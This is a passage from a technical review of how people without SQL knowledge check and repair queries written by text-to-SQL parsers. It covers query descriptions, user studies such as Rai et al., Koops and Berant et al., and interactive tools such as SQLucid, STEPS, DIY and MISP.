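| Correct query, more naturally | Find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. |

Both descriptions of the wrong query are faithful. The natural one repeats the question almost word for word, and most people would probably accept it. The literal one has a better chance of revealing the error, because "keep the first names that are on both lists" might make a careful reader think of two students called Alice, but it won't help a reader who doesn't think of them.

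The software would fail in a different way if it described the wrong query as "the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog". This description is unfaithful because it requires one student to own both animals, and the query does not. Even a careful reader would miss the mistake, because the description matches the question and the error is in the query, which the person cannot read.

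A faithful description can still fail if it is too coarse, meaning that it fits another query equally well and that query can give a different answer. Developers can fix unfaithful descriptions by repairing the program that writes them, but a description that is too coarse contains no error to repair. It needs more words, and the right words depend on the parser's mistake. Adding "even if these are different students" would expose the fault here, but it would not help with most other queries.

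### Different queries with the same description

Short, ordinary queries cause this problem too. The examples in the next table come from the errors that *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* found in the Spider benchmark.

| English that fits both queries | One query | The other query |
|---|---|---|
| Each singer's name and number of concerts | `JOIN` leaves out singers who have given no concerts | `LEFT JOIN` includes them |
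| The name of the youngest person | `ORDER BY age LIMIT 1` gives one name, even if several people are equally young | `WHERE age = (SELECT MIN(age) ...)` gives all of their names |
| How many countries are republics | `= 'Republic'` leaves out any country recorded as "Federal Republic" | `LIKE '%Republic'` includes it |

Zhong and colleagues consider the query in the middle column wrong in all three cases. Each time, the two queries give the same answer on some databases and different answers on others. For instance, the two counts of republics agree as long as the database column contains nothing longer than "Republic".

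A more literal description would help with some of these. "Countries whose form of government is exactly 'Republic'" might make readers wonder about other forms, if they know the database has any. For the singers, a literal description would have to explain that `JOIN` keeps only those who also appear in the table of concerts. If the `LEFT JOIN` version counts rows with `COUNT(*)`, it wrongly gives singers without concerts a 1 instead of a 0, because the database still keeps one row for each of them. The description "Each singer's name and number of concerts" also fits that query.

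The republics example also shows why it is hard to give people a simple rule for spotting mistakes. When the analysts in the study by Ipeirotis and Zheng searched for authors named Adam, the percent signs were wrong because they let in Abigail Adams. In the republics query, the percent sign is needed. A description can explain how the query matches text, but only somebody who knows what they want and what the column contains can tell which kind of match is right.

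Sometimes the ambiguity comes from the schema. Zhong and colleagues mention a table that lists each orchestra's recording company and the year the orchestra was founded. Someone asks which recording company was founded earliest. The table does not record when the companies were founded, so the reference query returns the company of the oldest orchestra. Translating that query as "the recording company with the earliest founding year" follows the column names closely but hides the mistake completely.

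Automatic checks can fail for the same reason. *Grounding Natural Language to SQL Translation with Data-Based Self-Explanations* (2024) presents CycleSQL, a system that explains a query's result and uses the explanation to decide whether the query is right. In one reported failure, CycleSQL did not interpret the join conditions and produced the same explanation for two different queries, so it approved a wrong one.

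If every description spelled out how the query treats ties, duplicates, missing values, unmatched rows and partial matches in text, a one-line question would get a paragraph in return, most of it about details that don't affect the answer. Some conditions are better left out. In an example from Ioannidis and Simitsis, a query finds pairs of actors who have appeared in the same film, and it requires the first actor's ID to be larger than the second's so that each pair appears only once. A literal description that includes this condition is baffling, and readers need only "pairs of actors who have played in the same movie". A program that shortens descriptions has to distinguish this comparison, which it can drop, from the words "exactly 'Republic'", which it has to keep.

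### When the model has seen the question

An interface usually has the user's question when it describes the query, so it can give the model both. Including the question lets the model use the user's words, but the model may also repeat the question instead of describing the query. In the cat-and-dog example, the question looks like a summary of the wrong SQL query, so the model may just paraphrase the question. The user would then find that the description matches what they asked, even though the query does not.

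No published experiment seems to have measured how often this happens, but *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence. It had language models judge whether generated SQL answered a question and compared their verdicts with those of human experts on 585 queries. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the experts 85.5% of the time when it judged without seeing a reference query. The published scores imply that the experts considered 159 of the queries wrong and that o3 caught 100 of these (63%) and accepted the other 59. It rejected only 26 of the 426 they considered correct.

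Pei and colleagues then added a step in which the model uses the benchmark's reference query to challenge its own approval. Agreement with the experts rose to 91.8%, and by the same arithmetic the number of wrong queries the model approved fell from 59 to 9. The extra step gave the model new information, and judging a query differs from describing it. Still, a model that overlooks a fault because the query looks like a reasonable answer to the question could easily leave the same fault out of a description.

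A capable model could guess the original question from a wrong query and describe that question instead, even if the question is withheld as a precaution, as it is in the first prompt in *Skeletons Matter*. For example, hardly anyone would want a list of the first names that cat owners and dog owners happen to share, so a model given a query for that list might describe a more likely request. Fixed templates and rules avoid this problem because their descriptions do not depend on what anyone is likely to want.

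The second prompt in *Skeletons Matter* would also be unsafe in an interface for users. It has the model revise the SQL if the question and the query do not match. In training data, either one can change as long as they end up matching. But if the description differs from what the user asked, revising the SQL to fit it would move the query further from the user's question.

### Non-experts choosing between descriptions

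Berant, Deutch and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts*, tested English descriptions of queries on people without technical training. The queries were in lambda DCS, a formal language for questions about a single table. Each grammar rule that builds a piece of the query also builds a piece of English, so the description always corresponds to the query, though the wording is clumsy. A description might read "maximum of values in column Year where column Country is Greece".

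Thirty-five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each received 20 questions about tables from Wikipedia. For each question, they saw the table and descriptions of the parser's seven best candidate queries, in random order. Colours and frames in the table marked the cells that each query used. The workers had to pick the correct query or answer "None".

The workers gave the right response 78.4% of the time. Berant and colleagues also report how often each way of choosing led to a correct query:

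| Who chose the query | Correct queries out of 700 |
|---|---|
| The parser | 260 (37.1%) |
| The workers | 312 (44.6%) |
| The workers, or the parser if they answered "None" | 341 (48.7%) |
| Someone who never made a mistake | 392 (56.0%) |

In the remaining 308 cases none of the seven candidates was correct, so the right answer was "None". Judging from the figures, the workers gave that answer about 77% of the time and approved a wrong query in the other roughly 70 cases. When there was a correct candidate, they picked it about 80% of the time. They were nearly as good at rejecting a set of wrong queries as at finding a right one, which is better than the programmers who judged assertions, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

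The third row of the table implies that workers answered "None" in 29 cases where the parser's first choice was correct. Falling back on the parser corrected these false alarms, but an interface that always did so would also overrule people who had correctly rejected every option.

A separate comparison tested the highlighting by giving ten workers both the descriptions and the highlighted cells, and ten others only the descriptions. The two groups were equally accurate, but workers with highlighting finished 20 questions faster, in an average of 16.2 minutes rather than 24.7 (median 16.6 rather than 20.7). But highlighting can be too coarse to distinguish two queries. Berant and colleagues show a table of footballers in which "more than 4" games and "at least 5 and also less than 17" mark the same cells, so readers can tell the queries apart only by their English descriptions.

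The descriptions helped, since workers who saw only the lambda DCS failed to identify the correct queries, although the paper gives no figure for this. But the study is a limited test of whether non-experts can check queries generated from their own questions. Workers only had to be over 18 and live in an English-speaking country, so some may have known how to program. They also checked queries for other people's questions, so they could not have changed their minds about what they wanted.

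Zhong and colleagues call it "unrealistic" to assume that non-experts can recognise the right program from a paraphrase when the program has complex semantics. They did not test this claim, and they were criticising several later systems that learn from users' feedback, not Berant and colleagues. The Mechanical Turk results show that descriptions can help non-experts with queries over a single table. Those queries never need a join, so the results do not refute a criticism about complex programs.

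The wrong candidates in the Mechanical Turk study were also often easy to tell from the right ones. For a question about which of two beauty contestants was older, the parser chose a query for the lowest age, and the worker chose one for the highest. Another question was about the last year in which a football team played in a certain league. One candidate selected the latest year in that league, and another selected the earliest year among the rows with the highest value in a cup competition's column. Both returned 2004, so the answer alone would not have exposed the wrong query, but anyone who read the descriptions could see that the cup was irrelevant to the question.

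A query's complexity seems to matter less than whether the wrong query differs from the right one in a word that the reader will notice. `WHERE government = 'Republic'` is about as simple as a query can be, but its description would still mislead many people. Parsers have improved a great deal since 2018 and now make fewer crude mistakes, such as confusing the lowest age with the highest, so the 78.4% success rate may be too optimistic for the errors that remain. A later experiment with 97 non-experts tested explanations of SQL itself.

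The workers also had seven descriptions to compare. Someone who sees "the highest value of column Age" next to "the lowest value of column Age" knows at once what to check. Most interfaces show one description and a confirm button, so users have to think of the alternatives themselves.

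## A controlled test of explanations on people without SQL

Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, measured how well people with no programming background can judge whether a single result is right, and whether a fuller explanation helps them. The participants were 97 undergraduates recruited through a psychology department. Another 18 left without finishing.

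### One result and a yes-or-no question

After ten practice questions, each participant worked through 30 questions from the Spider benchmark. The screen showed the question, the result of the parser's query and, below the result, an explanation, but never the SQL. Participants could click a button to see the database's tables, columns and a few sample rows. Rai and colleagues left out the other rows because people rarely have time to look through a large database. Participants then judged whether the parser's prediction was correct, and a message immediately told them whether they were right.

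The parser was T5-base, a small open language model that Rai and colleagues had trained on Spider. They chose it for its mediocre performance, since a good parser would have left participants with few errors to find. It was right on 17 of the 30 questions, so someone who accepted every query would have scored 56.67%.

The experiment had three groups, with participants assigned at random. The paper calls the groups low, medium and high, according to how much of the parser's working they saw. For the question "Return the name of the airport with code 'AKO'", the explanations looked like this:

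| Group | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Low | A confidence score, as a percentage |
| Medium | The score, and the question with "name", "airport", "code" and "AKO" highlighted |
| High | The score, and three steps in English: take all records from the table of airports, keep those whose code is AKO, return the airport's name. Each step had a view of the data, and the last two had their own scores and highlights |

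The score indicates the parser's confidence, and the highlighting indicates which words of the question most influenced its output, but neither describes the query. If the parser had produced the query that matches first names for the cat-and-dog question, the highlighting would probably have marked "first name", "cat" and "dog", as it would for the correct query. Highlighting might still expose a cruder mistake, because a word that did not influence the output should stay unmarked. Only the high group could read what the query did, in English that the software derived clause by clause from a simplified version of the SQL.

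### Half of the wrong results got through

| | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 32 | 35 | 97 |
| Correct results accepted | 68.82% | 68.56% | 72.77% | 70.16% |
| Wrong results rejected (catch rate) | 49.48% | 48.55% | 45.27% | 47.66% |
| All verdicts that were right | 60.44% | 59.89% | 60.85% | 60.41% |
| Average time per question | 17 s | 18 s | 36 s | 24 s |

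Participants accepted slightly more than half of the wrong results, despite the practice questions and feedback. Their catch rate was close to that of the programmers who judged assertions (49.0%). They answered about 18 of the 30 questions correctly, one more than if they had accepted every result.

The participants mostly had trouble telling which results to accept. They leaned only slightly towards trusting the parser too much, since the percentages in the table imply that they accepted 62% of the results when 57% were correct. Someone who accepted 62% of the results at random would have been right about 52% of the time, so the participants' 60% shows some skill, though not much.

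The three groups were almost equally accurate. The high group accepted more of the correct results than the other groups did, but also more of the wrong ones.

### Telling results apart and being willing to accept them

Overall accuracy mixes up two things, namely how well people can tell correct results from wrong ones and how readily they accept a result. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies decisions under uncertainty, separates them. It assumes that every result leaves the person with an impression of how wrong it seems. Wrong results seem worse on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the person rejects everything that seems worse than some personal limit. The measure d' (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

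d' = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Someone who is guessing rejects correct and wrong results equally often, so their d' is 0 whether they reject 10% or 90% of all results. Becoming stricter raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate but leaves d' unchanged.

Across all 97 participants, the catch rate was 47.66% and the false alarm rate was 29.84%. Their z values are −0.06 and −0.53, so d' is about 0.47. The same calculation gives 0.48 for the low group, 0.45 for the medium group and 0.49 for the high group. These values come from pooled percentages rather than each participant's verdicts, which makes d' somewhat too low if some participants were much stricter than others.

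A d' of 0.47 is small. If the theory's assumptions hold, a person at this level who saw a correct and a wrong result side by side would pick out the wrong one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They could catch 80% of the wrong results by being stricter, but would also reject about 64% of the correct ones.

The fuller explanation therefore seems to have affected people's willingness to accept results more than their ability to judge them. The high group accepted 65% of results and the low group 61%, while d' barely differed. The difference in acceptance is only about one result in 30, and with groups of this size it could easily be chance. The experiment could also have missed a modest improvement in d', though probably not a large one.

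In the experiment, the group with the most transparency accepted the largest share of wrong results, although a Virginia Tech project description, apparently for the same research, presents transparency as a promising way to reduce overtrust.

### More than 95% sure, and wrong

The confidence score may have been part of the problem. All three groups saw it, and it was above 95% even when the parser was wrong. One participant was struck by a prediction that was "99.99% certain, but was actually incorrect".

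The formula helps explain these high scores. A language model writes a query in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each one. Rai and colleagues took the plain average of these probabilities. Most tokens in a query are easy to predict, so the average can be high even when an important token is uncertain. Suppose a query has 20 tokens. The model gives 19 of them a probability of 100%, but the last is a choice between two columns, and the model gives the one it picks a probability of 50%. The average is 97.5%, although these probabilities imply that the query is as likely to be wrong as right.

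The score did vary somewhat with the difficulty of the questions, and Rai and colleagues think this is why the low group did best on the easiest and hardest ones. The high group did best on the two levels in between but much worse than the others on the hardest questions, perhaps because the explanations became too long. But only three of the 30 questions were in the hardest category, so its results could be quite different with three different questions.

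Participants in the high group complained about the length of the steps, although some found them educational. One participant in the medium group wrote that the AI was "often wrong but still convincing".

### Time, practice and trust

The high group spent 36 seconds on each question, about twice as long as the others, but was less than one percentage point more accurate. Even 36 seconds is little time to read a question, a result and several steps, let alone open the database and look at its tables.

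In the medium and high groups, verdicts that took longer were more often right, especially on hard questions. In the low group, they were less often right, presumably because there is little more to learn from studying a single percentage. Rai and colleagues conclude that explanations work if people take the time to understand them. That may be true, but participants chose how long to look, and people who take longer may be more careful in general, so making everybody wait a minute before answering might not have the same effect.

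Participants' overall accuracy declined over the 30 questions, even though they learned after every answer whether they were right. Rai and colleagues suspect that they became confused and tired. Only the medium group became more accurate, and it was also the only group that spent more time per question as the session went on.

Largely because of this, the paper recommends the medium level as the best balance between too little and too much information. The evidence is thin. The medium group had the lowest total accuracy of the three, so if it improved while the others declined, it must have started behind them. The trends are straight lines fitted through 30 averages, each from about 30 people. A longer experiment could show whether the medium group would overtake the others.

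Participants also rated their trust in the system before and after the test, on a 12-statement questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7. Average trust was 4.49 at the start. It fell in all three groups, but least in the medium group. Rai and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that people noticed they had trusted the parser too much. A simpler explanation is that the feedback had just shown them that the parser was wrong 13 times out of 30. Trusting a system less does not help much if people still can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Participants' general attitude to machines, measured beforehand with a separate questionnaire, made no significant difference to their accuracy.

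### How far the result carries

The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the explanations were better or worse than none. The confidence score could have misled all three groups about equally, and the English steps might have worked better without a score of 99% above them.

The parser is also old and weak, and people might catch an even smaller share of the subtler errors that a current model makes. But a current model could also write better explanations than the ones in this experiment.

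The students had little reason to care about the results, because they took part for course credit. Somebody else had written the questions, so they also lacked the knowledge of the subject that the safety officer would have. In other ways the experiment was easier than real work, since the students got practice questions and saw the right verdict a second after giving their own.

Some verdicts in the answer key may also be wrong, because Spider's reference queries contain mistakes. In those cases, the feedback would have misled participants.

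Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current model. Ipeirotis and Zheng tested a newer system, but only on people who knew SQL.

Rai and colleagues suggest several improvements, including one that would not require people to understand the query. The software or the user would ask a few related questions and compare the answers. For example, someone who wants the names of computer science professors over 56 could also ask for the names and ages of all professors in the department, and check whether the two lists agree. They did not test this idea. The same parser would handle all the related questions, so it could make the same mistake in each.

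### People who could see all the data

An earlier experiment did include a group that saw no explanation. *Building Interactive Text-to-SQL Systems* (Koops, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, analysed the answers of 284 people who said they did not know SQL. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All the questions were about one database of dogs, their owners and the staff who treated the dogs. No table had more than 15 rows, and participants could look at every row.

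Half of the participants saw words in the question coloured to match the columns that the parser had linked to them. The other half saw the same screen without the colours. For each question, the software randomly showed either the correct result or one with a planted error, so a participant who accepted everything would have scored about 50%. Participants had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give a reason.

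About 70% of the answers were right when judged by the first word alone, but only 35% when Koops also required a valid reason. By this stricter standard, the colours made no significant difference (35% with them and 36% without, p = 0.85), and participants took about 106 seconds per question either way. Koops claims that colours help with queries that list several columns, but this is based on comparing small subgroups afterwards, and a test of whether the effect of colour depended on the difficulty of the query was not significant (p = 0.196).

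One participant accepted an average because the number "looks very precise". Another assumed that "the computer knows how to calculate averages". A third correctly rejected a faulty result, but because one of the phone numbers looked odd. That number was in the database and had nothing to do with the error.

Rai and colleagues recorded only the verdicts, so their students may have caught some of the wrong results by luck in the same way. But the 35% probably understates how well participants did. A participant could check a result carefully and then write a lazy sentence about it, and explaining why a result is correct is harder than pointing out a mistake.

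How many people caught an error, with a valid reason, depended heavily on what the error did to the result:

| Question | What the faulty query returned | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Each owner's first name and their dog's name | Only the owners' names | 85% |
| Each professional's email, cell phone and home phone | No cell phone numbers | 60% |
| How many dogs are younger than average? | 15, the number of all dogs | 61% |
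| How many dogs have had no treatment? | 15, the number of all dogs | 36% |
| Average age of all dogs | The correct average, with a dog's ID number beside it | 10% |

In the first two cases, the screen lacks something the question asks for. The next two are plausible but wrong queries that omit a condition. The result is a single reasonable number, so a participant has to work out the answer from the tables, or at least notice that 15 is the total number of dogs. This is tedious but possible with 15 rows, and would be impossible with 15,000. Koops points out that the last case is hardly an error from the user's point of view, because the average is right.

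Koops's participants gave the right verdict more often than the students in the experiment by Rai and colleagues (70% against 60%), and the gap is larger when each result is compared with the score from accepting every query. Koops's participants also took over four times as long per question, could see all of the data, and judged some queries whose errors were easy to spot. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered most. Koops published the data in *Dataset 1 and 2 from Master Thesis Building Interactive Text-to-SQL Systems* (2022), so someone could calculate separate catch and false alarm rates from the yes-or-no answers.

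### Experts and non-experts

The same thesis compares what people with and without SQL knowledge want from such a tool, but not how well they can check its answers. Koops asked 242 people to choose between possible features and tested them on writing five SQL queries. Koops counted the 70 who wrote at least one query correctly as proficient and the other 172 as not proficient.

None of the 20 comparisons between the two groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. For example, 64% of the proficient group and 73% of the other group preferred an accurate system to one that explains itself. Participants from a bank tended to prefer the system that explains itself, but there were only 12 of them. Wanting the same features doesn't mean the two groups are equally good at finding errors. Some of the questions were also rather abstract for people who had never used such a system.

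To find out how much knowing SQL helps, researchers would have to show the same results to people who know it and people who don't. Neither Koops nor Rai and colleagues did this. Koops expects people who know SQL would do better, because they know what kinds of mistakes a query can contain. Many participants without SQL instead reported oddities in the data, such as the strange phone number, and missed that the query had selected the wrong things.

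## Interfaces that link the question, the steps and the data

In the experiment by Rai and colleagues, students could read the steps of a query but could only accept or reject the result. Several research tools let people do more with the steps. A user can point at a word to find the matching column, run the query up to a certain step, or rewrite a wrong step.

### What the tools do

NaLIR, a query interface from 2014, shows users how it matched the words of their question to tables, columns and values, and lets them replace a wrong match with another. The display can reveal that the query ignores a word. Spider's faulty query for the weight of the youngest dog takes the youngest pet of any kind, so "dog" would have no match. The display would not help with the faulty cat-and-dog query, because every word in that question has a sensible match.

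Other tools explain the query in steps. STEPS, by Tian and colleagues, lists them in the order the database carries them out, which is not the order in which people write SQL. A written query starts with `SELECT`, which determines what to show, but the database has to fetch and filter the rows first.

SQLucid, a later tool built on STEPS, also shows the data as they stand after each step. The software combines the chosen step with all the earlier ones and fills in any missing part of the SQL. For the question of how many pets weigh more than 10, it would run these queries:

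| Step the user clicks | Query that the software runs |
|---|---|
| Take all records from the table of pets | `SELECT * FROM pets` |
| Keep those with a weight over 10 | `SELECT * FROM pets WHERE weight > 10` |
| Count them | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM pets WHERE weight > 10` |

Moving the mouse over a table or column name in a step opens that table or highlights that column.

*DIY* ("Debug-It-Yourself"), by Narechania, Fourney and colleagues, presents a tool that combines word matching with a step-by-step explanation and a small sample of the database. The sample is small enough for users to work out the expected answer by hand and compare it with the query's answer. But a result from the sample can differ from the result for the whole database, and *SQLucid* reports that this confused people in two studies. SQLucid therefore runs every step on the full data, which avoids the inconsistency but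 can leave the user with thousands of rows.

In STEPS and SQLucid, users can also correct the query by editing its explanation. They can rewrite a step in their own words, add one or delete one. The software compares the old and new wording, and if the user has only replaced one column, table or value with another, it makes the same replacement in the SQL. For more complicated edits, a second semantic parser translates the new wording into SQL without changing the other steps.

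Tian and colleagues tested this second parser on descriptions that software had written and paraphrased, and it translated 90.6% of them correctly. A correction can therefore introduce a new mistake even if the user words it well. After each edit, the user gets a new explanation and has to check it.

### One question from start to finish

*SQLucid* contains an invented example in which a social scientist wants to know which airport had the most flights to the most popular destination in the first quarter of 2022. She types in her question and gets the name of an airport, but she can't tell whether it is the right one. The query has two parts, because it has to find the destination before it can find the airport. In shortened form, the explanation looks like this:

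| Step | Finding the destination | Finding the airport |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combine the flight table and the travel table | Take the travel table |
| 2 | Keep the records for January | Keep the records for the destination just found |
| 3 | Group them by destination | Group them by airport code |
| 4 | Pick the largest group | Pick the largest group |
| 5 | Return its destination | Return its airport's name |

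She isn't sure what "airport code" means, so she points at the words. The software opens the right table, and she recognises the codes from booking flights. She wonders why the query combines two tables, so she points at each table name and finds that one has the months and the other has the destinations. She then clicks on the step that combines them and compares a few of the combined rows with the originals.

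In step 2 of the first part, she finds that the parser has turned "the first quarter" into January and ignored the year. She changes the step to cover January to March, adds another step for the year 2022, and clicks a button to update the query. The software returns a different airport and a new explanation. She checks both and is convinced the answer is now right.

The corrected query may well be wrong, because her corrections apply only to the first part. The second part has no condition on the date, so it counts flights to that destination in every month and year. Someone who asks this question probably wants the count limited to that quarter too, which would make this another plausible but wrong query. But her question can also be read as using the quarter only to determine which destination was most popular, and in that case the query is right.

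She could see that the word "January" conflicts with her question, but she would find the missing condition only if she asked where each part of the query deals with the date.

The cat-and-dog query would be difficult to check in this interface too. Clicking the step that keeps cat owners would show a row for Alice Jones, and clicking the step that keeps dog owners would show one for Alice Smith. The user would have to compare the two lists and notice that the surnames differ. A small database built so that the correct and faulty queries return different results would always contain such a pair of students, but these tools show only the existing data.

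### Noticing an error and repairing it

A person can notice that a query is faulty without being able to repair it. Noticing the error requires doubting a query that may look perfectly reasonable. Repairing it also requires finding the faulty part and getting the software to correct it. Someone who notices an error but cannot repair it can still ask a colleague for help, but someone who never suspects an error will use the wrong answer, even if they could have repaired the query.

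A tool may help people correct a query without helping them notice that it is wrong. For example, a menu of other columns is useful to somebody who already knows that the column is wrong, but gives others no reason to open it.

Experiments on interactive tools mostly count how many tasks end with a correct query, but this does not measure how often people catch wrong queries. If every starting query is faulty and participants know it, the count measures how well they repair queries. If some starting queries are already correct, the count combines the parser's successes with the errors that people both noticed and repaired.

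### Experiments by the tools' designers

Ipeirotis and Zheng report from the original research that people with little knowledge of SQL completed 88 of 98 tasks with NaLIR, compared with 56 with a faceted search interface, in which users narrow down the data by choosing filters. The result suggests that NaLIR lets non-experts ask questions they could not ask otherwise. However, the count of completed tasks does not separate noticing a wrong query from repairing it, and it includes any tasks in which the first query was already right.

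In an exploratory study, Narechania and colleagues watched 12 people use DIY to notice and repair errors in queries. Tian and colleagues point out that the study reported no objective measures, such as completion rates or times. Participants checked queries by going through the steps and changing the sample data. Some found the explanations of joins hard to follow, according to Ipeirotis and Zheng. This is a serious weakness because joins can contain errors that can't be seen in the rest of the query, such as leaving out every singer who has given no concerts.

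The experiments on STEPS and SQLucid produced the largest gains. They had almost the same design. The STEPS experiment had 24 participants, ten of whom had never used SQL, and the SQLucid experiment had 30, including 15 who had never used it. Each participant worked with the new tool, with DIY and with MISP, a dialogue system that asks the user yes-or-no questions about the query. They had ten minutes with each tool for eight tasks from Spider. For each task, they read a description, typed a question in their own words, and then checked and corrected the query.

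| | MISP | DIY | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS experiment: tasks completed, out of 8 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Share of completed tasks that were right | 57% | 68% | 86% |
| SQLucid experiment: tasks completed, out of 8 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Share of completed tasks that were right | 56% | 67% | 85% |

The two experiments may share some participants, so it is safer not to count them as independent confirmations. The averages for MISP and DIY are the same to the first decimal place, sessions averaged 79 minutes in both experiments, and both papers attribute nearly the same remark about learning SQL to participant 12.

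Neither experiment separates noticing a wrong query from repairing it. In the SQLucid experiment, the first query was right in 48% of the tasks with SQLucid, 48% with DIY and 51% with MISP. If these shares also hold for the tasks people completed, and nobody made a correct query wrong, then participants repaired about 71% of the wrong queries with SQLucid, 37% with DIY and 10% with MISP. These estimates are rough and probably too high, because people may have skipped the tasks in which the parser did worst.

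People normally have to notice that a query is wrong before they can repair it, so participants using SQLucid may have caught about 70% or more of the wrong queries. The students in the experiment by Rai and colleagues caught 48%. But the SQLucid participants spent about a minute and a half on each completed task, much longer than the students did. They could also look at all of the data, and half of them knew at least some SQL.

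However, knowing SQL made little difference to how well participants did with SQLucid. On average, those who had never used SQL got 5.4 of the eight tasks right, those who knew the basics got 5.7, and fluent users got 5.9. Only five participants were fluent, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage. Still, this is some of the best evidence that people who don't know SQL can find and correct errors in a generated query.

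Participants did not find all the wrong queries. The remaining 15% comes to about one wrong query per participant in ten minutes, in tasks they had treated as finished. Their average confidence in the queries was 6.42 out of 7 with SQLucid, 5.29 with DIY and 3.79 with MISP. Confidence was higher with the tools that produced more correct queries, which is reasonable. But we cannot tell from the averages whether people were less confident about the queries they got wrong.

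A smaller experiment with eight participants removed parts of SQLucid:

| Version | Tasks completed, out of 8 | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Editable explanation only | 4.9 | 81.6% |
| With highlighting of tables and columns | 5.5 | 83.1% |
| With intermediate results | 5.9 | 83.5% |
| With both | 6.4 | 84.3% |

The additions seem to have saved time, but they can't have done much for accuracy, since the shares differ by less than three percentage points and participants varied by far more than that. Most of the advantage over DIY and MISP probably comes from the editable explanation.

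*SQLucid* also describes a test in which its first author, who had designed the tool and knew databases well, used it for 100 tasks and got 89% right. The author still made mistakes in checking. In one task about French citizens, the author's query searched for "French" in a column that contains "France".

Tian and colleagues used a simulated user to measure repair alone. Their program compared each generated query with the correct one and fixed every faulty step. This raised accuracy from 57.6% to 97.9%, so STEPS can make nearly every repair if somebody knows exactly what is wrong. Real users reached 86% accuracy, on different tasks and with a time limit.

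### Three aids against editing the SQL

Unlike these experiments on STEPS and SQLucid, the one in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023) had a condition without any aid. Its 26 participants corrected SQL queries either unaided, by editing the SQL directly, or with DIY, MISP or SQLVis, which draws a query as a diagram. Nine were novices, ten knew the syntax or had taken an introductory course, and seven were experienced. In 45 minutes, they got through 22 queries on average, with a method chosen at random for each query.

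| | Queries repaired correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the SQL directly | 55% | 110 s |
| DIY | 56% | 111 s |
| SQLVis | 60% | 116 s |
| MISP | 53% | 129 s |

The methods did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.82) or time (p = 0.52), although for easy queries direct editing took 32 seconds, compared with 56 to 96 seconds for the aids. Difficulty mattered far more than the method, since participants repaired 73% of the easy queries but only 30% of the hard ones.

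Every query in the experiment was faulty, so the experiment measured how well participants repaired errors. The tutorial taught them how to fix errors, and after a few queries they would have expected an error in each one. If a participant moved on without changing a query, Ning and colleagues treated it as skipped and removed it from the analysis. These cases made up less than 10% of the data, but they would include any in which someone mistook a wrong query for a correct one. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the aids help people notice errors.

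Most participants found DIY useful for identifying the wrong part of a query, but half said it was not useful for repairing the query. Half of the participants also ranked DIY as the most useful method overall. These are opinions, and people who have good reason to think a query is wrong may overestimate how much a tool would help them when they have no such reason.

The comparison with direct editing is also flawed. When a participant ignored the aid and edited the SQL by hand, Ning and colleagues counted the task as direct editing. Experienced participants used DIY in only 53% of the tasks that offered it and SQLVis in 43%, while novices used them in 86% and 88%. The results for direct editing therefore include a larger share of work by experienced participants, which probably makes the aids look less effective than they are. With only about 140 tasks per method, the experiment could also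 easily have missed a gain of ten percentage points.

### Why the results differ

Ning and colleagues found that DIY and MISP did not help people repair more queries than they could by hand. In the experiments on STEPS and SQLucid, editable explanations worked better than DIY and MISP. These findings are compatible, but none of these experiments directly compared editable explanations with giving people no help.

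The null result conflicts with the promising results that earlier researchers had reported for the three aids. Ning and colleagues think the main reason is that the errors in their study were harder. Earlier evaluations used simpler mistakes, while theirs came from three strong parsers of the time, on a benchmark with many tables and complicated queries. They first published the experiment in a shorter paper, *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The longer version adds an analysis of a parser based on GPT-4, which made fewer errors, distributed similarly across the types. This makes the results somewhat less dated than the parsers, although no participant saw a GPT-4 query.

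A likely reason STEPS and SQLucid did so well is that they let people make more kinds of repair than DIY does. DIY's menus can replace one column or value with another, but they cannot add a missing condition or rearrange a query. Participants using DIY had to make those changes in the SQL itself, which a novice can hardly do. Easier tasks cannot explain the results, because the STEPS and SQLucid tasks also came from Spider and included the "extra hard" ones that Ning and colleagues left out.

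Being able to check a repair probably matters as well. STEPS and SQLucid produce a new explanation after every correction. One participant who used DIY in the experiment by Ning and colleagues reported, "I did not trust my own edits nor the suggested changes". MISP sometimes damaged correct parts of the query. When one participant asked for a different column in the result, the system also changed the column that joined the tables.

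Researchers may also favour their own tools without meaning to. DIY's code was not public, so Tian and colleagues rebuilt it from its description. Their tutorial for STEPS lasted six minutes, compared with three for MISP and two for DIY, because STEPS had more features. But they gave all three tools the same visual style, and in the SQLucid experiment all three tools used the same parser. Ning and colleagues tested tools that other people had designed, so they had less reason to hope for a particular winner. All five of them also helped design STEPS, however, so the two teams were not rivals.

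In the experiment by Ning and colleagues, people repaired 56% of the faulty queries with DIY. In the SQLucid experiment, they repaired a rough estimate of 37% with much the same tool. The difference may be because participants in the SQLucid experiment did not know which queries were faulty, so they had to notice the errors first. They also had less time, harder tasks and less knowledge of SQL, and any of these could account for the gap.

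The SQLucid experiment is closer to using such an interface at work, where nobody tells people which queries are wrong. But about half of the first queries in that experiment were wrong, and participants had just watched a tutorial about correcting them. At work, people who have received twenty good answers in a row may not open the explanation of the next one.

### When the software asks the questions

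With all of these tools except MISP, the user has to start the checking. In a clarification dialogue, the system asks the user about the parts of the query that the parser is unsure of. MISP might ask whether the query should use a certain column, and the answer changes the parser's probabilities for the next pieces of the query. DialSQL, a similar system, offers several options. In an example from Ipeirotis and Zheng, it asks whether the user means the "sales amount" or the "number of sales".

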